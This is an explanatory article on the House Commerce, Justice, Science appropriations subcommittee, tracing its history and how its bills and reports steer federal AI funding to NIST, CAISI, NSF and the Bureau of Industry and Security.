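# The House Commerce, Justice, Science Appropriations Subcommittee and federal AI funding

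## The subcommittee and how it came to fund NIST, NSF and BIS

The House Appropriations Subcommittee on Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, or CJS subcommittee, drafts the annual House bill that funds the Commerce Department, the Justice Department, NASA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and eight smaller bodies. It is one of the House Appropriations Committee's twelve subcommittees, each of which writes one annual spending bill. In the 119th Congress (2025–2026) it has 13 members, eight Republicans and five Democrats. The Senate Appropriations Committee has a corresponding subcommittee that writes the Senate's version of the bill.

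Three agencies in the bill matter a good deal for artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the government's AI testing centre, NSF pays for a large part of academic computer science, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls on AI chips. They share a bill for reasons unrelated to AI. NIST and BIS are in it because they belong to the Commerce Department, and NSF joined them in 2005, when House leaders wanted to separate NASA from the veterans' budget.

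### Who creates programmes and who pays for them

An appropriation is a law that allows an agency to spend a stated sum, usually for one fiscal year. The fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year it ends. An authorization creates or continues a programme and may include a suggested sum, but it provides no money. Under the Constitution, no money can leave the Treasury without an appropriation.

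In the House, separate committees authorize programmes and fund them. The Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the House Science Committee) writes the law that governs programmes at NIST and NSF. It could create a new AI testing programme at NIST, define its tasks and authorize a budget, but the programme would have no money to spend until appropriators provided it. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science Committee's briefing paper for a July hearing on the president's research budget, says that both agencies receive their regular funding through the annual CJS appropriations act.

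The amount Congress appropriates can differ greatly from the amount it authorizes. In March 2005 John Culberson, a Texas Republican on the subcommittee, argued that NSF's yearly increases should be much closer to the 15 percent target in the foundation's authorization law, as the American Institute of Physics reported in *Tough Appropriations Hearing for OSTP and NSF Budget Request* (2005). By June the full Appropriations Committee had approved a 3.1 percent increase, according to the Computing Research Association's *Appropriations Update* (2005).

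Still, appropriators care about authorizations, if only as a matter of respect. At the same March hearing, two Democrats on the subcommittee objected that NASA wanted money for a new moon and Mars programme without first asking Congress to authorize the change. "You can't come over here and roll us," one of them, Bud Cramer of Alabama, told the president's science adviser.

### What the agencies do about AI

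NIST is the federal measurement laboratory. It keeps the national standards of measurement and develops methods for testing and calibration. Its AI work extends this role. It researches how to measure AI systems and produces voluntary standards and guidance for companies, such as its AI risk management framework.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests advanced American and foreign AI models for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats. It was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in 2025. Its money comes from Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS), the account that also pays for NIST's laboratories. CAISI has no line of its own among NIST's three main accounts.

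NSF, an independent agency that Congress founded in 1950, gives grants for basic research outside medicine, mostly to universities. It chooses among proposals by peer review. In fiscal 2024 it was the largest federal funder of university research in computer and information sciences, the field that includes most academic AI research.

BIS decides which sensitive goods and technologies, including advanced AI chips, may leave the country, and enforces those decisions. In its report on the latest House bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), the House Appropriations Committee asked BIS to trace who holds controlled items, with advanced semiconductors as the priority. The committee also supported hiring more officers to check abroad how buyers use what they bought.

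### NIST and BIS came with the Commerce Department

Until the 1920s the House sorted its spending bills largely by topic, so one bill might pay for an agency's activities and another for its salaries. In 1920 the House gave all appropriations to a single committee. Starting with the fiscal 1923 bills, that committee reorganised its subcommittees around the executive departments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations Subcommittee Structure* (2023). One of the new subcommittees handled the Commerce and Labor Departments.

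From then on, an agency's place in the executive branch mostly determined which subcommittee funded it. Whichever subcommittee funded the Commerce Department also funded NIST (called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988) and BIS (a much younger bureau, called the Bureau of Export Administration until 2002).

Commerce moved around a fair amount. In 1924 Congress combined its bill with the one for the State and Justice Departments, and in 1939 the House split Labor off. Commerce had a subcommittee to itself from 1955 to 1960, shared one with general government accounts in 1961, and in 1962 rejoined State, Justice and the judiciary. That grouping lasted until 2005. (Records of the subcommittees before 1946 are thin, and the Congressional Research Service infers much of the early structure from the bills themselves.)

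The same rule still applies. For fiscal 2027 the administration proposed moving the Bureau of Labor Statistics from the Labor Department to Commerce, so the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) lists the bureau's $600 million request under Commerce.

### NSF followed NASA in 2005

NSF belongs to no department, so the rule did not place it with Commerce. Until 2005 its money came from the Subcommittee on Veterans Affairs, Housing and Urban Development, and Independent Agencies, known as VA-HUD. The final fiscal 2005 law provided $129.0 billion for the agencies under VA-HUD, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations for FY2005*, and NSF competed for that money with veterans' health care and public housing.

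NASA was in the same position, and it had the support of Tom DeLay, the House majority leader. In the final negotiations of 2004, DeLay had intervened to secure more money for NASA without cutting veterans' programmes. The VA-HUD bill was the only one of the thirteen appropriations bills that the House could not pass that year. DeLay then drew up a plan to abolish the VA-HUD subcommittee and pressed the new Appropriations chairman, Jerry Lewis, to be bolder than he might otherwise have been, according to Government Executive's *House chairman to propose appropriations overhaul* (2005).

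Lewis gave a more general reason in the announcement that SpaceNews reprinted. He said that with ten subcommittees instead of thirteen, members would spend less time on the floor and more time overseeing agency spending. Both motives were probably real. Having fewer bills did improve the chance of finishing them before the fiscal year began, but that does not explain why the choice of NASA's new subcommittee got so much attention. Lewis gave no reason specific to NSF, which seems to have been moved simply because NASA was.

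Lewis's first plan, in January 2005, would have put NSF and NASA in the Energy and Water bill with the Energy Department's programmes. Computing researchers disliked the idea. Members with Energy Department laboratories in their districts were likely to fill that subcommittee, and they were used to earmarks (money for named local projects). The Computing Research Association argued in *DeLay Gets His Appropriations Reorganization* (2005) that NSF, which had few earmarks, might have lost out. If the January plan had survived, NSF's AI grants would now share a bill with the Energy Department's supercomputers, and NIST would be funded in a different one.

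Lewis announced the revised plan on 9 February, and his committee had adopted it by 15 February. Roll Call reported that day, in *Senate Shelves Approps Changes for Now* (2005), that senators were in no hurry to follow. The plan moved NSF, NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to a renamed Subcommittee on Science, State, Justice, and Commerce. The Senate announced its own version, with twelve subcommittees, on 2 March, according to NSF's *NSF under New Jurisdiction after House and Senate Reorganize Appropriation Subcommittees* (2005).

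The American Institute of Physics reported that most observers thought the change was good for science. The Computing Research Association at first called it a net gain because NSF no longer had to compete with "two relative behemoths". By June the association was less positive, since NSF now competed with the State and Justice Departments and money was just as tight.

### State left in 2007

The Senate moved the State Department to its foreign operations subcommittee, while the House kept it in the science bill. State had received $8.5 billion, according to the University of Colorado's *Senate Reorganizes* (2005). Such a mismatch makes the last stage of the process harder, because subcommittees that cover different agencies have to reconcile their bills. Government Executive had warned of this problem before Lewis acted.

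Democrats took control of both chambers in January 2007, and the new Appropriations chairmen, David Obey in the House and Robert Byrd in the Senate, agreed on twelve matching subcommittees. They wanted to pass the fiscal 2008 bills individually and on time, which Congress had not done since 1994, when the two men last chaired the committees, according to Government Executive's *New appropriations leaders aim to finish fiscal 2008 bills on time* (2007). The House moved the State Department's funding to its foreign operations subcommittee, and the CJS subcommittee took its present name. The CJS subcommittee also lost the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission to a new subcommittee on financial services and general government.

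The structure has held, but appropriations have fallen behind schedule. President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 CJS act on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year.

### What shares the ceiling

The present bill covers the following:

- **Commerce Department:** NIST, BIS, the Census Bureau, the weather and oceans agency NOAA, the Patent and Trademark Office, the International Trade Administration, the telecommunications agency NTIA, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and two agencies for regional and minority business development.
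- **Justice Department:** the FBI, the Bureau of Prisons, the Marshals Service, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the firearms bureau ATF, the U.S. attorneys, the department's other legal offices, and grants to local police and for crime victims.
- **Science:** NASA, NSF and OSTP.
- **Related agencies:** the U.S. Trade Representative, the International Trade Commission, two civil rights bodies (the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Commission on Civil Rights), the State Justice Institute, the Legal Services Corporation and the Marine Mammal Commission.

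All of them draw on one allocation, the spending ceiling that the full Appropriations Committee sets for each subcommittee. In the fiscal 2027 House bill it is $77.341 billion. The table compares some of the House amounts with that total. The NSF figure is from Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related* (2026), and the others are from the committee report.

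| Agency or account | House bill, fiscal 2027 | Share of $77.341 billion |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | $24.438 billion | 31.6% |
| Federal prisons, salaries and expenses | $8.225 billion | 10.6% |
| NSF | $7.0 billion | 9.1% |
| Marshals Service | $4.745 billion | 6.1% |
| Census Bureau | $1.490 billion | 1.9% |
| NIST, all accounts | $1.300 billion | 1.7% |
| BIS | $450 million | 0.6% |
| CAISI, within NIST | up to $15 million | 0.02% |

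These shares are slightly too high because the $77.341 billion is a net figure, after rescissions and other offsets, and the agencies' sums add up to more than that. For the FBI, the last enacted figure is a better guide. The bureau received $10.6 billion in fiscal 2026, about 13 percent of the $82.6 billion that the Congressional Research Service counts for that year before offsets.

NIST, NSF and BIS together account for about 11 percent of the House total, and most of that has nothing to do with AI. The most CAISI could receive is less than one-eighth of the House bill's $125 million increase for prison operations.

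A shared ceiling also means that one agency's gain tends to be another's loss, so funding for the three agencies that matter for AI can move in different directions within a single bill. The House total is $670 million below the fiscal 2026 level, and most of the cuts fall on science, research and economic programmes, as Bloomberg Government reported in *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026). The committee added $799 million for the Marshals Service and $243 million for the Drug Enforcement Administration. It cut NSF by $1.75 billion but nearly doubled BIS's funding, adding $215 million. In its report, the committee reserved its few increases for "key national interests", including countering China. Export controls fit that description, but research grants apparently did not.

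Much federal AI work is outside the subcommittee's jurisdiction. The House Appropriations Committee's *Subcommittee Jurisdiction* (2007) places the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency under the defence subcommittee, the Energy Department and its national laboratories under Energy and Water, and the Department of Homeland Security under its own subcommittee. A CJS member who thinks the Pentagon has too much AI money and CAISI too little cannot move money from one to the other in the CJS bill. That is possible only when the full committee divides the overall total among its twelve subcommittees.

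## How the annual bill and report steer AI money

The full committee's division of the overall total is one step in a yearly process that starts with the president's budget and ends with each agency's spending plan. Congress can steer AI money at most of these steps, but only some of its instructions are law. For example, the fiscal 2026 CJS act (Public Law 119-74) contains no sum for CAISI. The $10 million usually given as CAISI's funding for that year is a maximum set in a document that accompanied the act.

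### The request and the hearings

NIST sends its budget request to the Commerce Department, which sends a departmental request to the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The president then sends the whole budget to Congress. For fiscal 2026 the administration requested $831.9 million for NIST (*Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026*, NIST, 2025). MeriTalk reported that this was $325 million below the fiscal 2025 level, a cut of 28 percent. The comparison with the final amount in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* implies that the request for STRS, the account that funds CAISI, was about $757 million.

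Agencies also submit detailed justifications of how they would spend the money, which the Senate Appropriations Committee calls its primary tool for evaluating requests. Congress can ignore the president's figures, but if the committees give no direction of their own on a programme, the purposes in the request become the baseline for judging whether the agency later changed its use of the money, according to the Senate committee's *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025).

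The CJS subcommittee questions agency heads at hearings, and other members of Congress and outside groups write to its leaders with requests. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) led a coalition letter supporting more money for NIST.

Members can also request earmarks, some of which pay for AI. Glenn Ivey, a Maryland Democrat, obtained $1,031,000 in fiscal 2026 funding for an AI centre at the University of Maryland. Citizens Against Government Waste's *University of Maryland* lists the earmark under STRS, the account that also funds CAISI.

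### Two allocations and two reports

The House and Senate committees each set their own allocation, so the two subcommittees rarely start from the same total. For fiscal 2026 the House bill provided $76.824 billion and the Senate bill $79.711 billion, a difference of almost $2.9 billion.

At its July 2025 markup, where members amend and vote on a draft bill, the CJS subcommittee rejected the administration's proposed cut and gave NIST $1.28 billion, nearly $123 million more than in fiscal 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee approved its version that month by 19 votes to 10. The full House committee filed its bill on 12 September.

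Each committee publishes a report with its bill. The bill, which is the proposed law, mostly sets totals for whole accounts. The report explains how the committee wants agencies to divide those totals and adds deadlines, requests for briefings and statements of concern. In Senate Report 119-44, the committee named AI among the research fields it wanted to support at NIST, NSF and NOAA. The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), House Report 119-272, reserved the few funding increases for fighting fentanyl and countering China.

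Directions in the House and Senate reports can still apply after the two chambers agree on a final bill. For fiscal 2026, they applied unless the negotiators provided otherwise, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026). The CJS subcommittee can therefore influence NIST through an instruction in the House report that the Senate never voted for, as long as the negotiators don't override it.

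### The final agreement

Fiscal 2026 began without a CJS act. After a 43-day government shutdown, Congress passed a continuing resolution that ran until 30 January 2026. A continuing resolution is a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded, usually near the previous year's level. House and Senate appropriators negotiated through December and released a common text on 5 January.

The subcommittees seem to have made most of the decisions. Tom Cole, chairman of the full House committee, said in a House debate that he and the senior Democrat, Rosa DeLauro, had urged subcommittee leaders to settle matters themselves (Congressional Record, 2026). He recalled telling them, "If you don't send us anything up, you are making us happy."

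Other members had little chance to change the result. According to the House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 6938* (2026), they submitted forty amendments, but the House considered the bill under a closed rule, which allows no floor amendments. The rule did provide for a separate vote on whether to keep the CJS part of the three-bill package. The House passed the package by 397 to 28 on 8 January, and the Senate by 82 to 15 a week later.

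The final CJS total, $78.011 billion according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bill Summary*, fell between the House and Senate totals. It was much further from the president's request. In *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for CJS*, a Congressional Research Service report, James (2026) calculated that the act provided $15.2 billion more than the administration had requested, before offsets.

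### A floor of $55 million and a ceiling of $10 million

CAISI's figure is in the joint explanatory statement, where both chambers set out how to divide the final sums among programmes. The statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's continuing AI research and measurement science, of which "up to $10,000,000" is to expand NIST's AI efforts through CAISI.

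"No less than" sets a minimum, so NIST may spend $60 million on AI research, but $50 million would fall short of the direction. "Up to" sets only a maximum, so NIST could give CAISI $10 million, $4 million or in principle nothing and still comply, as long as its AI work as a whole received $55 million. The statement therefore protects funding for NIST's AI research in general much better than it protects funding for CAISI, which tests advanced models.

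The ceiling's scope is less clear. In June 2026, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gave CAISI's starting level for the next budget as $11.0 million, which is $1 million above the ceiling. The $10 million ceiling may apply only to money for expansion, leaving NIST free to support CAISI from elsewhere in STRS. The starting level may also come from an earlier plan.

### More money for the account, less for the laboratories

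On paper, NIST had room to be generous. STRS rose by $392 million, or 46 percent, and Federal Budget IQ reported the increase in those terms. But the fiscal 2026 account included $405.3 million of earmarks, while the fiscal 2025 account had none. NIST's own laboratory programmes, which include its AI work, receive what is left:

| STRS, enacted amounts | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
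| Whole account | $857.2 million | $1,249.2 million | +$392.0 million |
| Earmarks | $0 | $405.3 million | +$405.3 million |
| Laboratory programmes | $857.2 million | $843.9 million | −$13.3 million |

Laboratory money fell by 1.6 percent before inflation. The $55 million floor for AI is about 6.5 percent of the $843.9 million laboratory total, and CAISI's $10 million is about 1.2 percent. Because the total shrank, any money NIST adds to its AI work has to come from its other research, such as physical measurement or cybersecurity.

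Earmarks also distort the change in NIST's total budget, which rose from $1,157.0 million to $1,847.1 million. Without earmarks, the fiscal 2026 figure is $1,183.9 million, an increase of $26.9 million. That increase comes from construction and maintenance of NIST's own buildings, which gained $40.2 million. NIST budgets are easier to compare across years with earmarks removed, particularly when one of the years is fiscal 2025.

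### What binds NIST

An agency must obey the text of an appropriations act, but it generally has no legal duty to follow instructions in a committee report or explanatory statement unless the act adopts them.

The leading case is *Lincoln v. Vigil*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 1993. The Indian Health Service had run a programme for disabled Native American children in the Southwest, and in 1985 it ended the programme to use the staff for a national effort. Congress had discussed the programme in committee documents but had never written it into an appropriations act, instead giving the agency a lump sum for Indian health care. The Court held that the agency could decide how to divide a lump sum, that courts could not review the decision, and that committee reports did not create a legal requirement. It added that an agency that ignored Congress's expectations might face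 "grave political consequences".

STRS is mostly a lump sum. The act, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), gives NIST $1,249,239,000 for necessary expenses. The paragraph limits spending on official receptions to $5,000 but sets no amount for AI or CAISI.

Section 4 of the act gives the explanatory statement the same effect on the allocation of funds "as if it were a joint explanatory statement of a committee of conference". Congress needs this clause because the appropriators negotiated the bill informally, without the conference committee that would normally have produced such a statement. The clause does not obviously give the document more force than a conference statement has, and under *Lincoln v. Vigil* a conference statement alone would not bind NIST to a particular division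 of its lump sum.

Elsewhere in the act, Congress used stronger wording. NOAA must spend about $4.86 billion of its operating money for the purposes "and in the amounts specified" in the statement's tables, so those tables have the force of law. The act likewise requires NIST to provide $405,331,366 for the listed STRS earmarks, in the listed amounts, and forbids it to transfer the money to any other purpose. The University of Maryland therefore has a firmer legal claim to its $1 million than CAISI has to any of its $10 million.

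Appropriators could remove the difference by adding one clause to the STRS paragraph. They may prefer not to, because a sum written into law is hard to adjust when circumstances change, and NIST might reasonably want to move money between AI projects during the year. BIS has less of this problem because it has its own account, so its total is in the act.

### Moving money after the act

Reprogramming means moving money within an account to a different use. Section 505 of the act regulates it by requiring agencies to notify both Appropriations Committees 30 days before making any of a list of changes. Because this requirement is law, it gives the statement's divisions of money some indirect force.

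The list includes starting or ending a programme and moving, reorganising or renaming an office, so a change like the one that turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI would require notice under this act. Increasing an existing programme's funding by more than $500,000 or 5 percent, whichever is less, also requires notice, as does cutting a programme's funding by 5 percent.

If NIST treated the $55 million for AI research as one programme, 5 percent would be $2.75 million. An increase of more than $500,000, the lower of the two limits, would require notice, but a cut would require it only at $2.75 million. For a $10 million CAISI programme, both limits are $500,000. However, the negotiators set the $10 million as a ceiling, so NIST could argue that giving CAISI $8 million is not a cut.

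The House proposed looser rules, with 15 days' notice and limits of $500,000 or 10 percent. The final act uses the Senate committee's 30-day notice period and 5 percent limit.

Section 505 requires only notice, but the explanatory statement forbids reductions to the programmes it lists without the committees' prior approval, according to Federal Budget IQ. However, a committee has no legal power to block an executive decision on its own, because the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). It can object and take that objection into account when it writes the next bill.

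The last step is the spending plan, which the agency's head must sign. Section 528 gives agencies 45 days after enactment to send it to the committees, and for fiscal 2026 the deadline was 9 March. The plan is the first document from which Congress could expect to learn how NIST intends to use a sum such as "up to $10,000,000", and it is supposed to arrive before the subcommittee marks up the following year's bill. The timeline that Gates and Szakal presented on 16 June listed NIST's fiscal 2026 plan as under executive-branch review. By then the House had marked up its fiscal 2027 bill.

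### Fiscal 2025, a year without a new report

Fiscal 2025 is a useful test of how much the reports matter. Congress never completed the regular CJS bill and instead passed a full-year continuing resolution (Public Law 119-4), with no new explanatory statement to divide the sums.

The resolution funded no earmarks in the CJS agencies, so the whole $857.2 million in STRS was available to NIST's laboratories, slightly more than they received a year later under a regular act. But no fiscal 2025 statement set a minimum for AI research at NIST or a maximum for CAISI, and it was open to dispute how far the previous year's directions applied to the new money.

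Congress tried to fill the gap by requiring spending plans, but in July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee wrote that the Commerce Department, NASA and NSF had "failed to provide substantive spending plans". NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so the committees had neither new instructions in place for its AI work nor an adequate account of what the department was doing.

The Senate committee responded by reducing the three agencies' power to transfer money between accounts. The fiscal 2026 act also requires spending plans to be at least as detailed as those for fiscal 2024, apparently because appropriators did not want anyone to use fiscal 2025 as the standard.

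### Why agencies usually comply

An agency that ignores a report may win in court and still lose funding, because it has to ask the same subcommittee, often the same members and staff, for its budget every year. This is the main reason to think CAISI's line in the statement matters despite its weak legal status.

The committees can also threaten to take away agencies' freedom to reallocate funds. The House Appropriations Committee described this practice, called reprogramming, as a matter of comity, or mutual respect between Congress and the executive branch. It warned that if that respect failed, it might write detailed limits into the law. Agencies would then need new legislation to make changes that now require a letter. Most budget officials would presumably rather follow a report than lose that freedom.

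But this reasoning depends on an agency's leaders wanting to protect its budget. In 2025 the administration was trying to cut NIST's budget by more than a quarter, and threatening an agency with less money has little effect when the administration has asked for less. The missing spending plans also suggest that the threat is weak. Three agencies disregarded a requirement in the law, which makes it harder to believe that they would always follow one in a report.

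The administration has also withheld money that Congress appropriated. In late August 2025, Trump proposed cancelling $4.9 billion of foreign aid, so close to the end of the fiscal year that the funds could expire before Congress had to respond. The Supreme Court allowed the administration to keep about $4 billion frozen while the litigation continued. That money was outside the CJS bill, but the episode weakened the assumption behind all twelve appropriations bills that agencies will spend what Congress provides. Several Democrats defended the fiscal 2026 package in January partly because of this concern. Madeleine Dean of Pennsylvania, a member of the CJS subcommittee, said the package would reassert Congress's power of the purse.

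CAISI's funding is probably safer than that of many programmes in the bill. The administration wants CAISI to grow and asked for more money for it in fiscal 2027, so there is less reason to expect a fight over spending the $10 million. STRS money also remains available until NIST spends it, so NIST would not lose it when the fiscal year ends on 30 September. A long review of the spending plan could still delay CAISI's hiring and testing, which matters in a field that changes within months.

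## Chairs and ranking members, and the AI provisions in their bills

The CJS subcommittee has had three chairs since 2019: Democrats José Serrano and Matt Cartwright, and Republican Hal Rogers. Serrano had the clearest influence on AI policy, through a paragraph in his 2020 report directing NIST to begin work on a framework for managing AI risks. The AI Safety Institute received its first funding while Rogers was chair, but senators had requested the money.

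### How members get the chair and what it gives them

The majority party fills the chair, and the minority party picks the ranking member, its senior member on the subcommittee. Long service helps a member get either post. Serrano was already ranking member when Democrats won the House in 2018, and Cartwright had been Serrano's vice chair. Grace Meng of New York had been next after Cartwright on the Democratic roster for four years when he lost his seat. She replaced him (Zhang, 2025, *Congress Selects New Top Appropriators for Science Agencies*).

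A ranking member does not always become chair, though. Robert Aderholt of Alabama was the ranking Republican for four years, but Rogers became chair after Republicans won the House in 2022. Aderholt became chair of the subcommittee that funds health and education, and stayed on the CJS subcommittee as an ordinary member.

The chairman of the full committee can also reassign subcommittee chairs. Tom Cole did so when he took over in April 2024, but Rogers was one of eight subcommittee chairs who kept their posts, according to NCC Washington Report's *Newly Installed House Appropriations Chair Tom Cole Reshuffles Subcommittee Leadership Positions* (2024).

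| Years | Bills written | Chair | Ranking member | Senate majority | President |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Fiscal 2020, 2021 | José Serrano (D-NY) | Robert Aderholt (R-AL) | Republican | Trump |
| 2021–22 | Fiscal 2022, 2023 | Matt Cartwright (D-PA) | Robert Aderholt (R-AL) | Democratic | Biden |
| 2023–24 | Fiscal 2024, 2025 | Hal Rogers (R-KY) | Matt Cartwright (D-PA) | Democratic | Biden |
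| 2025–26 | Fiscal 2026, 2027 | Hal Rogers (R-KY) | Grace Meng (D-NY) | Republican | Trump |

Rogers had chaired the subcommittee before. At its first hearing of 2023, he said he was "honored to serve as Chairman of this important Subcommittee, once again," according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*.

The chair oversees the first draft of the House bill but does not set the allocation. The chair also runs the hearings, speaks first at them, and presents the committee report to the House, as Cartwright did with the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2022* (2021). The chair then leads for the House in talks with the Senate subcommittee. This role may be the most valuable, given how much Cole wanted subcommittee leaders to settle among themselves in the fiscal 2026 negotiations.

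Rogers has used some of this power to try to bring a federal prison to Letcher County, in his eastern Kentucky district. The CJS bill funds federal prisons. Opponents say he tried to do this by requiring a quick decision and keeping federal courts from hearing challenges, according to Burris (2026), in *Rogers to continue four-decade stint serving Eastern Kentucky in Congress*.

### Serrano and the AI risk framework

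In Serrano's first bill, for fiscal 2020, the House committee approved $751 million for STRS, the NIST laboratory account, to cover work that included cybersecurity, quantum information, 5G, additive manufacturing and AI. That was $140 million more than the Trump administration had requested, according to Breaking Defense's *HAC Pumps Up NIST Research On Emerging Tech* (2019). Congress enacted $754 million.

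The next year's House bill was more specific. It raised STRS by $35 million to $789 million, which was $137 million above the request, and the report reserved at least $10 million of the increase for AI research. The report also increased funding for quantum science by at least $8 million, forensic science by $3.7 million, and 5G by $1.4 million. These sums come from House Report 116-455, the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2021* (2020).

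The same report instructed NIST to use part of the AI increase to set up a process in which outside groups would help identify the steps needed to develop an AI risk framework. The framework would cover risks to the "reliability, robustness, and trustworthiness" of AI systems. NIST had 180 days from enactment to establish the process and set a timeline, and then had to give the committee biannual updates until the framework was finished and public.

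AI was not a main focus of the bill. The report's summary begins with several pages on policing and racial justice, and covers AI and quantum science together in one sentence.

Five and a half months later, NIST received a second, stronger mandate in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The Act is Division E of the fiscal 2021 defence authorization act, according to *National AI Initiative Act*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Its framework provision, now in the U.S. Code, gave NIST two years from 1 January 2021 to work with other public and private organisations on a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI, and required NIST to keep the framework up to date.

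The two mandates fit together fairly well. The House report called for a process and a timeline, while the Act called for the framework itself and described what it should contain. Only the Act had the force of law, but as an authorization it provided no money. The House report proposed money for the first steps. President Trump signed the fiscal 2021 appropriations law on 27 December 2020, so the report's 180-day deadline fell in late June 2021, eighteen months before the Act's.

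NIST asked the public for comments on the framework in 2021 and published it in January 2023. The trade news site ExecutiveGov reported that Eddie Bernice Johnson, who then chaired the House Science Committee, presented the work as compliance with the Initiative Act. Her committee writes NIST's authorizing laws, so she had some reason to describe it that way. The appropriators' instruction came first, but it was the statute that obliged NIST to produce a framework, and NIST would probably have produced one without Serrano's paragraph.

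A different AI instruction in the 2020 report is better evidence of the subcommittee's own influence. The committee asked for an account of how the Commerce Department was carrying out *U.S. Leadership in AI*, an earlier plan for federal involvement in technical standards. It wanted the account "no less than 180 days" after enactment, presumably meaning "no later than". NIST wrote the account and cited House Report 116-455 in it.

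### Cartwright's larger bill

NIST did much of its work on the framework while Cartwright was chair, under instructions Congress had issued before he took over. His own first bill stands out for its size. The full committee approved $81.3 billion for fiscal 2022 on a party-line vote of 33 to 26, according to *Appropriations Update* by the lobbying firm Lewis-Burke Associates (2021). Serrano's last House bill had provided $71.5 billion.

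An extra $10 billion eases the competition among the bill's agencies, but it shows little about AI in particular, and Cartwright did not make the decision alone.

Regular discretionary funding continued to grow for another year, reaching an enacted level of $83.8 billion in fiscal 2023, the last year for which Cartwright wrote the House bill.

### Rogers and the first money for the AI Safety Institute

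Rogers took over as funding was shrinking. In *Senate Report 118-62*, even the Democratic-controlled Senate Appropriations Committee proposed only $71.7 billion in regular discretionary funding for fiscal 2024, which was $12.1 billion (14 percent) less than the year before. The final agreement cut funding for NIST and other agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, NIST Seeing Haircuts in FY2024 Spending Bill*.

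The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, months after both chambers had started work on their fiscal 2024 bills. In January 2024 a group of senators wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee asking for $10 million to establish the institute, according to ExecutiveGov (2024). Their letter, which Senator Todd Young's office published, was addressed to Jeanne Shaheen, the Senate subcommittee's Democratic chair, and Jerry Moran, its Republican ranking member.

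The final bill, which appropriators released in March, included "up to $10 million" for the institute. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced the funding in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* as a "down payment" on balancing safety with innovation. Republicans Young and Mike Rounds and Democrats Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell praised the decision on 7 March in *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024).

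The first money designated for the institute seems to have entered the bill during the final negotiation, at the Senate's urging. Rogers led the House side and could have resisted, but he at least accepted a small sum for a body that a Democratic administration had just created.

The fiscal 2026 agreement again allowed "up to" $10 million for the institute, which had by then become CAISI, even though Republicans had taken the Senate and the White House. Rogers was chair both times and may have protected the funding, but appropriators also keep the previous year's amount when nobody presses them to change it.

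Rogers's fiscal 2025 House bill shows his priorities within NIST a little better. It would have cut the agency's total funding by $45 million from the fiscal 2024 level, leaving it $83.5 million below the Biden administration's request. The bill would have increased funding for STRS, according to the House Appropriations Committee's report, so the cuts would have fallen on other parts of NIST. Congress never enacted the bill and passed the full-year continuing resolution instead.

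### What the leaders have said

The leaders have not emphasized AI when describing their own priorities. When Rogers began his second term in 2025, he singled out NOAA's weather alerts, said that NASA would "remain a top priority", and spoke of "rooting out waste". Meng stressed "public safety and education", jobs and the cost of living. Zhang's summary of the two announcements mentions neither AI nor export controls.

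Rogers had come a little closer to discussing AI in April 2023, when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo testified before the subcommittee. He opened by calling the department's mission critical to "furthering American innovation", a phrase broad enough to include AI, patents or fisheries research.

Rogers's bills, which emphasize countering China, reveal more about his priorities than these remarks do. The remarks he made in 2025 to introduce his priorities did not suggest that the export-control bureau would do so much better than NASA.

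Meng's record suggests an interest in university research. She has argued for larger budgets for NSF and for NASA's education office, and in 2022 the Science Coalition, a nonprofit group, gave her its Champion of Science award. More money for NSF would help academic AI research, but her support for it does not show an interest in testing advanced models or controlling chip exports.

### How much the chair explains

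A chair's influence is hard to separate from other political changes that happened at the same time. Serrano and Rogers each became chair when their party won the House. Cartwright succeeded a fellow Democrat, but a new president took office and Democrats gained the Senate majority in the same month.

The change in 2025 offers a cleaner comparison, because Rogers stayed while the presidency and the Senate changed hands. His fiscal 2025 bill gave NIST $83.5 million less than President Biden had requested, and his fiscal 2026 bill gave it about $450 million more than President Trump had requested. Trump's request was far lower than Biden's, and the House bill did not make a matching cut, so the swing presumably does not reflect a large change in Rogers's support for NIST.

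Serrano, a Democrat, had responded to Trump's earlier requests in much the same way, adding about $140 million to STRS in each of his two bills. Chairs from both parties therefore rejected the cuts Trump wanted at NIST.

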